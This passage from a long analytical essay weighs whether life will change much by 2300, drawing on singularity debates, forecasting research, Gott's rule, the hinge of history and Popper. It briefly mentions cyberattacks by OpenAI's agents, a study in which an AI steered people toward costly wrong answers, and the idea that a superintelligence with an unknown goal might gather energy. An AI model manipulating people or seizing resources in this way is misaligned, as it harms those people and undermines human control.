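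Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict a singularity, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and many quantities that once grew rapidly have leveled off, as world population is doing. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence could convince Thorstad before a singularity happened. The paper implies that evidence of high growth continuing through many rounds of improvement could. Nobody has that evidence yet. The speedups in AI progress since 2024 look more like one or two changes of pace than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

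How much evidence the hypothesis needs depends on how improbable it was to begin with. If its initial probability is 1 in 1,000, the evidence has to be about 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, just to reach even odds. If the initial probability is 20 percent, a ratio of 4 is enough. Some well-informed doubters are now near 20 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent. These are only two people's opinions, but they make it harder to ignore the hypothesis as a fringe claim until somebody proves it.

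Thorstad next makes the familiar argument that good ideas become harder to find. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

That is true, but the machine workforce grows over the same rounds. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion (λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5), twenty doublings make further progress about 1,000 times harder, while the amount of research the machines can do rises about 33,000-fold. A defender of Thorstad told readers who raised this kind of objection that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive and asks only for a strong argument to overcome them. The limited estimates of returns to AI research that Chan and colleagues cite are the beginning of such an argument.

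Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because a single one can slow the whole process, just as a few tasks that machines can't do would limit the speed of AI research. Thorstad doubts that people could make mining, factory construction and power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight. Another of Harris's readers replied that AI developers can often replace a scarce input with a plentiful one, for example by using computing power to produce more data, though so far this has worked mainly in mathematics and programming.

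The argument is strong against Bostrom's 18 months, but it doesn't imply that life will stay much as it is. If technology in general advanced at a steady ten times its past rate, the changes that Nordmann's grandmother saw in about eighty years would take about eight.

Thorstad's fourth argument concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to run into similar limits. But a limit slows growth only when it is close. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible on that much power. A data center that uses a gigawatt has enough power for 50 million brains. Engineers may never match the brain's efficiency, and Nordmann is right that people can't necessarily build everything that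 is physically possible. Thorstad's examples show that one way of improving chips is running out, but they don't show that machine intelligence is near its limit.

His last and most interesting argument draws on work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind hardware, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

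But whether performance rises linearly depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system for rating chess players, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his critics to name a measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon is a candidate. It measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. In March 2025, METR found that this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

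This doesn't fully meet the challenge, since a system that can do two-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as intelligent as one that can do one-hour tasks. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, which is a problem both for people who predict a thousandfold increase, as Thorstad points out, and for anyone who says the increase so far has been linear. The feedback loop depends on how much more research gets done when AI systems improve, which is easier to measure. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, that effect is large and growing, but still below the level at which acceleration would sustain itself.

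### Two philosophical defenses

After arguing for doubt, Thorstad examines two well-known arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet he helped design the computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He is clearly right that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

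Bostrom's argument is more careful. He writes the rate at which intelligence grows as

optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that the capacity of computers has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, recalcitrance has fallen in inverse proportion to capacity *I*. Once the machines do the research, effort rises in proportion to *I*. Capacity then grows at a rate proportional to *I*², which is hyperbolic growth.

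Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues measured. He concludes that improvements have become harder to make, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

The chip figures alone don't support that conclusion, because the effort needed to add a transistor fell roughly 160,000-fold over the same period. If Bostrom's model includes that decline, growth is proportional to about *I*^1.8 instead of *I*², and *I* still becomes infinite at a finite date. Thorstad's rebuttal works only if intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors, so it depends on his last argument and on the unresolved question of how to measure intelligence.

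In a footnote, Thorstad distinguishes the claim he disputes from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. One of Harris's readers proposed using "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26 percent a year. Thorstad's paper does not rule out such growth, which would end the present state of the world within a few years.

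### AI as normal technology

One can also expect rapid progress in AI and slow change everywhere else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between *invention*, the development of new AI methods; *innovation*, the development of products that use them; and *diffusion*, the spread of those products as people and organizations learn to work with them. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same title give an example from software. Language models are the invention, and a program that helps people write code is the innovation. Early adopters then make simple apps for themselves, and after full adaptation, everyone's software might be highly personalized.

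Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. The history of electricity supports this expectation. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half. Owners had built their factories around a central steam engine, and they gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the whole building.

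Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They said they had never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. They also explained why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They don't think it will lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology. Narayanan was still making the case in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

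If new models can't count for or against the view, the evidence has to come from how people use them, and so far it is mixed. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. It spread far faster than electricity did at first, partly because people could use it without rebuilding anything. But Bloom's survey of executives found little effect on productivity. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians, calls the adoption of these tools so normal that it is boring. Even Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes part of the point. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of it, saying he has long argued that current models are less productive because they lack a basic ability to learn.

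Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, that AI won't be able to do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both look doubtful. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best human forecasters were still ahead of every AI model in October 2025, but the institute projected that models would catch up in about November 2026. Catching up wouldn't refute the prediction, but it would make a limit near human performance less plausible. In a study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), people took a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to influence their answers. An AI model was more persuasive than paid humans, even when steering people toward wrong answers that cost them money. The human persuaders weren't professionals, so this doesn't refute the persuasion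 prediction either.

AI companies themselves are a difficult case for the theory. A company that uses one model to develop the next doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or other industries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly its staff adopted AI. They wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 AI agents were writing and editing whole files. Risks can also arise during development, as with the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that chips, electricity and real-world testing still lie outside the company's control. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic itself thought AI would most likely keep speeding up software engineering while people stayed in charge of research.

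*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, correctly argues that a technology can affect society gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike any earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They say their framework may eventually need revision, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. But even if they are right, the present won't last, because by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They also compare today's forecasters to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have predicted electricity or computers.

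### How good have the forecasts been?

People have been making singularity forecasts for sixty years, which is another reason to distrust them. The table adds a forecast by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon to those of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Forecaster's age at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can by 1985 | 69 |
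| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | 83 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and a surprise if after 2030 | 85 (in 2030) |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | 97 |

Simon's and Good's forecasts were wrong. The thirty years Vinge predicted ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead and looks far less eccentric than it did in 1993.

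The last column matters because some people suspect forecasters' motives. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect this to become possible around the time they turned 70. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive just early enough for them to benefit from it. If this were true, the dates would be better evidence of forecasters' fear of death than of the technology's prospects.

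Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster could expect to die, assuming a lifespan of 80 years. If the law held, many predictions should have fallen close to that year. Only about 13 percent came within five years of it, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

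Their test doesn't rule out a looser version, in which forecasters expect to live to see the event. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, soon enough for most adults to live to see it. But if a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both say "twenty years", they are not both choosing the date to fit their own lifespans.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and that predictions still open in 2012 looked much like those that had already failed. If people in every decade expect human-level AI in about twenty years, their forecasts contain almost no information about when it will arrive.

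More recent forecasts have changed differently. In surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers may have been responding to real progress or to publicity about it.

Experts have also made the opposite mistake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated long-term risks to humanity and the chances of nearer developments. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. In 2025, the institute scored the questions whose answers were known. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

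| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030, and the superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting record, had a median of 2035.

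The same participants overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen without fossil fuels, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. Being right about a short-term question such as the Olympiad doesn't make someone's forecasts for the end of the century reliable.

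AI test scores are also easier to predict than AI's effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a detailed forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about almost everything else, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but note that he mostly misjudged the effects on society, as he has acknowledged. Good and Simon's dates for machines matching human minds were decades too early, while the 2022 superforecasters' dates for specific achievements were years too late. This record is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates in both directions, but it gives little reason to simply move them later.

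### No singularity does not mean no change

The world of 2300 could be very different from today's even if the skeptics are right and there is no singularity. An argument against a singularity is therefore not enough to show that the future will resemble the present.

Ruling out a singularity would make a standstill only slightly more likely, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone gives these probabilities for the period up to 2300: 20 percent for a singularity, 40 percent for a slower transformation, 20 percent for stagnation with a shrinking population, 10 percent for collapse, and 10 percent for a standstill. Disproving the singularity would remove the first possibility and leave the others in the same proportions. The probability of a standstill would rise from 10 percent to 12.5 percent, and the odds would still be seven to one against it. Thorstad claims less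 than a disproof, so his arguments should raise that probability by less.

Several of the skeptics' reasons also make other kinds of change more likely. If ideas become so hard to find that AI can't speed up research for long, growth will probably slow too, which would end business as usual. Even if the effects of AI spread as slowly as those of electricity, the time left before 2300 is several times as long as electricity needed to transform industry.

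Nordmann describes his grandmother's life to show that technology has not sped up since her time. She was born when hardly anyone had electric light and died when nuclear weapons could destroy whole countries. Although no machine redesigned itself during those years and nobody's life expectancy approached 500, anyone who had predicted in the 1880s that daily life in Germany would stay roughly the same for eighty years would have been wrong.

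## Is "little will change" the safest forecast?

Even in the 1880s, people who expected daily life to stay roughly the same for another year were nearly always right. Most of today's laws, governments and borders will still exist next month. Forecasters therefore usually start from the status quo and look for a reason to move away from it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes this among its general tips, "since the world changes slowly most of the time", and says it applies especially when change would require people or organizations to agree.

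### How often nothing happens

Prediction markets provide a rough check. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) found in *Whether Is Not When* that 74 percent of its settled yes-or-no markets had ended in No. The share varies by subject and platform. According to figures through the end of 2025 in Le (2026), *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, about 69 percent of Polymarket's political markets ended in No, as did 62 percent of all markets on its rival Kalshi.

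A market can end in No even when the status quo changes. If ten candidates run for president and each has a market, nine markets end in No even if the government changes hands. A market on a football match has no status quo. The selection of markets also understates stability, because people open markets on events that seem possible and not on near-certainties, such as whether France will still exist next week.

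Questions that ask whether something will happen by a certain date are more useful. Fan and colleagues studied 282 sets of such questions about geopolitical conflicts, each with several deadlines, and recorded the prices every day. A forecast of "no change", meaning that the event would not happen, was right for 96.1 percent of these daily records over the following week, but for only 67 percent over the period up to the latest deadline. Many of the questions concern the same few conflicts, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with thousands of independent records.

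For example, a week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, 25 markets were still open on whether it would do so by a particular date. The seven with the earliest deadlines ended in No and the other 18 in Yes. Traders put the chance of a strike at 20 percent by the end of February and 75 percent by the end of December.

A forecaster can have an excellent record and still miss the events that matter most. Someone who predicted every year that the Soviet Union would survive would have been wrong only once, in the year it collapsed. Polymarket reported that its prices a month in advance were on the right side of 50 percent in 90.4 percent of markets. But Fan and colleagues found that, for unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, prices had reached 50 percent a day beforehand in only 56 percent of cases.

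### What Tetlock's forecasters found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for a study he published in 2005. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts had difficulty doing better than even simple statistical models. They struggled to beat base-rate forecasts, which assume that things will change as often as they have in the past, when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

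Whether a base rate favors stability or change depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If a country's leaders last five years on average, the present leader will probably still be in office next month, but probably not in twenty years. Tetlock's results support forecasting from past frequencies, which over a long enough period means forecasting change.

Sticking too closely to an existing estimate can also be a mistake. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project later won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its researchers found that forecasters both overreacted and underreacted to news, but that underreacting was the bigger problem. The tournament's questions were generally about events a month to a year ahead (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*), so the tournament provides no direct evidence about forecasts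 for 2100.

The longest test is in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes in national borders. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which 5 to 25 percent of cases would change in 25 years, so a forecast of "no change" was bound to be right at least three-quarters of the time.

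Even so, the forecasters had information that a "no change" forecast leaves out. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports a score of 0.97 for specialists' 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation and 0.89 for generalists'. If you picked one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, the specialists would have given the first a higher risk about 97 percent of the time. The samples were small, and the task was fairly easy, since Pakistan was a more obvious candidate than Iceland. But the result is evidence that people can sometimes foresee, a generation ahead, which slow-moving things will change.

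Tetlock and colleagues also describe how a habit that works for short-range forecasts can mislead people over longer periods. A yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about 63 percent over a century, but some people average the yearly risks and conclude that the century's risk is also 1 percent. Others decide that a country is stable and then give nearly the same answer for 5, 10 and 25 years. If people don't recalculate the risk for longer periods, "little will change" can seem as safe a forecast for a century as for a year.

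### A rule based only on age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how much longer something will last from its current age. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and assumed that his visit came at no special time in its life. That gave a 50 percent chance that between a quarter and three-quarters of the Wall's life was over. If so, it would stand for another third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account that the Wall came down twenty years later, within his limits.

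Gott published the general rule in *Nature* in 1993. If something has lasted *T* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

If now is a random moment in something's lifetime, the fraction of that lifetime already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Something that has lasted *T* years so far will last at least *t* more if that fraction is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the probability of this is also *T*/(*T* + *t*).

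By this rule, anything has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Its yearly chance of ending starts at about 1/*T* and falls as it gets older, because survival is evidence of durability. The table applies the rule to several things people might mean by "the present".

| What has to last | Age in years | 10 more years | 100 more years | Until 2300 | 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
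| The nuclear age | 81 | 89% | 45% | 23% | 7% |
| Modern economic growth | 250 | 96% | 71% | 48% | 20% |
| Civilization with cities and writing | 5,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| The human species | 200,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The forecast of "no change" in modern growth is very safe for a decade, fairly safe for a century, slightly more likely to be wrong than right for 2300, and poor for a thousand years.

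### Old dogs and baseball teams

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) argues that Gott's reasoning stops working once the forecaster knows how old the thing is. In a large group of dogs, for example, about half are in the first half of their lives, so a dog of unknown age has an even chance of having more life ahead than behind. But a 14-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 28. Once we know its age, we should predict from what we know about how long dogs live.

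In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 across the six bets. Gott declined, saying that he didn't make bets and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole group. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

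For the rule to work on things of known age, half of those that reach any given age must go on to reach twice that age. Of 1,000 things that reach their first birthday, 500 would have to reach their second, 250 their fourth and 125 their eighth. The prior probability of a total lifetime *L* must then be proportional to 1/*L*². This pattern is the same whether we measure in days or millennia, so it suits something whose natural lifetime is completely unknown. Caves accepts the rule as the best available guess in such cases, but thinks such cases are rare.

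His other example was the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that hadn't won the World Series since 1908. In 2008 Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without winning it, but they won in 2016. If each of the 30 teams had the same chance every year, the probability of such a long wait would be 3.5 percent. A losing streak has a natural time scale much shorter than 99 years, because players, managers and owners change far more often than once a century.

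Modern growth has natural time scales too. Under the rule, it has a 38 percent chance of lasting another 400 years. But by then, energy use growing at its historical rate would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so growth could continue only if each unit of energy produced far more output or the economy expanded into space. The UN expects world population to peak in the 2080s, and AI companies are trying to automate research now. These are all reasons to expect growth at today's rate to end sooner than its age alone suggests. The main evidence against this is that income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily for 150 years.

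### Which past should count?

In the table, the rule gives modern growth a 71 percent chance of lasting another century and civilization a 98 percent chance, but the higher figure doesn't reflect any new information about the world. A forecaster can get a more reassuring number just by choosing an older reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a probability.

The two percentages are compatible because they concern different things. Civilization survived the arrival of iron, printing and electricity, though each changed how people lived. A 98 percent chance that there will still be cities and writing in 2126 is therefore almost no evidence about whether people will live as they do now. Anyone who cites 5,000 years of history to defend a standstill would need to identify a feature of the present that has stayed the same throughout that time.

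One such feature is that people do all the advanced thinking on Earth. They have done it for as long as the species has existed, so by the rule they have a better than 99.9 percent chance of still doing it a century from now. But applying the rule here repeats the mistake about the old dogs, because we know more than the age of the arrangement. Companies are building machines to take over that work, and even the unreliable forecasts of when they might succeed contain information that the age of the species doesn't. Caves thinks a forecaster usually learns more from watching how something develops than from a carefully formulated prior.

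### Is this the hinge of history?

Gott's rule assumes that the present is an ordinary moment, but some philosophers think it is very unusual. Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", because people will soon have far greater powers and must survive the next few centuries to use them well.

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that Parfit's claim is quite unlikely to be true. In MacAskill's version, the claim is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilization that one day spreads to the stars. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, instead of investing them for later.

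MacAskill's first argument is that someone with no other information should expect to be a typical member of the whole population. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If a hundred trillion are to come, it is still one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He notes that this ratio is around 3 for a randomized controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that the case for the hinge rests on informal arguments.

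He also finds the claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, but we don't doubt a jumbled order when we see one. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important time ever should suspect their own reasoning, because recent events are vivid and people tend to look for support for causes they already favor.

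Mogensen (2022) replies in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought this time was critical because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

The prior chance that this century is the most influential is tiny only if we assume survival. In a 2019 draft that Mogensen quotes, MacAskill estimated that an average of about a million centuries were still to come, and concluded that the chance of this one being the most influential was one in a million. Mogensen objects that we should average the chance across possible futures, not the number of centuries. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that ten million remain. The average is about nine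 million centuries, but if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the overall chance is slightly above 10 percent.

If *N* is the number of centuries left, the prior is the average of 1/*N*, which can be far greater than 1 divided by the average of *N*. This is a decisive objection to the one-in-a-million figure. It doesn't make the hinge claim likely, though, because the last century would rank first even if nobody alive in it could prevent the end.

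MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could hardly have made good choices about how to help people centuries later. If knowledge keeps growing, people in the future should have more influence than we do. Mogensen answers that the choice today is between spending and investing, so a rise in what spending can achieve doesn't favor investing if the value of investing has risen just as much. He also finds the distinction between the two unclear. For example, MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing, but apparently counts changing a society's values as spending.

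MacAskill's paper also mentions Ord's proposal to give earlier people a higher prior chance of being the most influential. MacAskill objects that the answer would then depend heavily on the choice of reference class, which is also the main weakness of applying Gott's rule to the present.

### Every long-run view is strange

Karnofsky gives a different argument that our time is unusual in the essay "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild". He goes through the possibilities in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. If people or their digital successors spread across the galaxy soon, we live at the start of that expansion. The same is true if it takes 100,000 years, because that is hardly visible on a timeline of the galaxy. If growth slows down and never recovers, we live at "the tail end of the fastest economic growth" that will ever happen. And anyone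 who says that humanity will never leave Earth is saying so only moments, on the galaxy's timeline, after the first computers and spacecraft.

The first two cases require a galactic civilization to be possible, which many people doubt. The case of slowing growth doesn't, and it matters most for cautious forecasters. A future without further acceleration implies that a burst of growth unmatched in the entire history of the species, including its future, happened to occur in the last few lifetimes, even though such a future seems modest because it involves no strange machines.

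Karnofsky's time scale is also a weakness, because an era that is very brief on a timeline of the galaxy can still outlast everyone alive in it. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he describes trying to see the world as an observer billions of years old would, and suggests that people overestimate the stability of "how things have been for generations". To such an observer, a Sumerian scribe 5,000 years ago also lived at an extraordinary moment, just after the first cities, but the scribe's grandchildren lived much as he had.

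### Influential or only temporary

MacAskill agrees with Karnofsky that the present rate of growth can't continue indefinitely, and he calls the rapid progress of the last 250 years a historical anomaly. He considers this anomaly the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential, though it doesn't distinguish this century from the next few.

This is consistent, because the claim that this century is the most influential needs far more evidence than the claim that its conditions won't last. Only one century can be the most influential, but conditions can change in every century. If we knew that civilization would last another million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance that any given century is the most influential would start at 1 in 10,000. Raising that chance to even odds would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

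Gott's rule gives a starting chance of 29 percent that modern growth will end within a century. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise that to even odds. Someone who distrusts the rule and starts at 5 percent would need a ratio of 19. The conclusion also isn't fishy in MacAskill's sense, because people in 1800 and in 1900 could have predicted that their way of life wouldn't last another hundred years, and they would have been right both times.

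Either claim can also be true without the other. Falling birth rates could slowly end modern growth without giving anyone unusual power over the distant future. A few people might also found an institution that shapes the next million years while most lives around them go on as before. So even if Parfit is wrong about the hinge of history, a forecast that little will change by 2300 could still fail.

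## How can anyone reason about consequences that cannot be foreseen?

A forecast for 2300 can fail because of a discovery that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this alone made the course of history unpredictable in principle. He was arguing against historicism, his term for the belief that history follows laws toward a definite end. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that capitalism would give way to socialism.

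### Why nobody can foretell a discovery

Popper gave the argument in five steps in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
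4. A science of history that makes predictions, as physics does, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step, which he found convincing in itself because nobody can know today what people will only find out tomorrow. Anyone who could have described the internet in full working detail in 1957 would have invented it then. Popper later published a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. One predictor might still predict another's results, but a society includes all its own predictors, so there is none outside it to predict the society's results.

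McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, illustrates the argument with Malthus, who expected mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx is another example, and his case shows that publishing a forecast can help to make it false. His books added to human knowledge, and capitalists could read them, learn what might cause a revolution, and change those conditions.

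The argument rules out fewer predictions than its third step suggests. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished these conditional predictions from prophecies, which are unconditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, while human society is not isolated and keeps changing in new ways.

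Popper's argument also lets people predict that discoveries will happen. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, notes that we can sometimes predict that scientists will solve a problem, though not how. He compares this to guessing the height of a tree. Someone who thinks it is about 25 feet tall can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between one inch and 100 yards. Forecasters can likewise be more confident if they give less detail.

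Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, shows how useful a forecast without details can be. No engineer in 1974 could have described the chips of 2004. But Intel's 8080 chip of 1974 had roughly 5,000 transistors, and doubling that every two years gives about 160 million by 2004. Intel's Pentium 4 had about 125 million that year.

Popper would have called this a trend, not a law, because it could last only as long as the conditions behind it. World population also followed a curve, until families became smaller. Rescher adds that we can estimate how much undiscovered oil there is because we know the size of the Earth, but we have no similar way to estimate how much knowledge is left to find. The past pace of discovery is therefore better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few centuries.

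A forecast that life in 2300 will be much like today's is also a prediction about future knowledge. It implies that nobody will discover anything that changes the basic conditions of life, or that people won't use it if they do. Popper's argument therefore doesn't favor this forecast. Anyone who makes it has to know something about what three centuries of research will find, while someone who predicts only that there will be some large change doesn't have to say which discovery will cause it.

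Experts have often been wrong about what science will not achieve. Rescher quotes Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who wrote before the discovery of nuclear fission that it was "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Millikan dismissed the possibility although the chemist Frederick Soddy had already speculated about atomic bombs.

### Predicting what a better mind will do

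Popper's limit applies to ordinary human discoveries. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described "an opaque wall across the future". This limit would be much stronger than Popper's because it comes from minds more capable than ours. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, Vinge said that everything after their arrival was "completely unknowable".

The idea came from a story Vinge proposed about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

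Vinge didn't fully accept his own claim. In the 1993 essay he considers how bad a future with superhuman machines might be, and says people are free to choose the starting conditions and make the outcome less harmful. Choosing would be pointless if nobody could tell which starting conditions were better.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains how someone can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. When the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, an amateur can't guess Kasparov's moves but can be fairly sure he will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport may not know any of the turns in advance, but she can predict where the car will end up. Both predictions depend on knowing what someone is trying to do and believing they are good at it.

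Arbital has a thought experiment to show that this is real knowledge. Suppose that before every turn by Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, you write down how likely you think each possible move is. Another program then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. You would have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. If Deep Blue made a surprising move, you would think it had found something you had missed, whereas you would think the same move by the random program was a blunder.

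This refutes the claim that we can know nothing about the actions of a superior mind. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, while a machine more intelligent than people might have a goal that nobody knows. Arbital's answer is that some means are useful for almost any goal, so we might expect such a machine to gather energy even if we didn't know its goal. If several powerful machines or governments wanted different things, it would also be hard to predict which would succeed. Yudkowsky's argument lets us predict what lies beyond Vinge's wall only to the extent that we know who will have power and what they will want.

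### Is prediction irrelevant?

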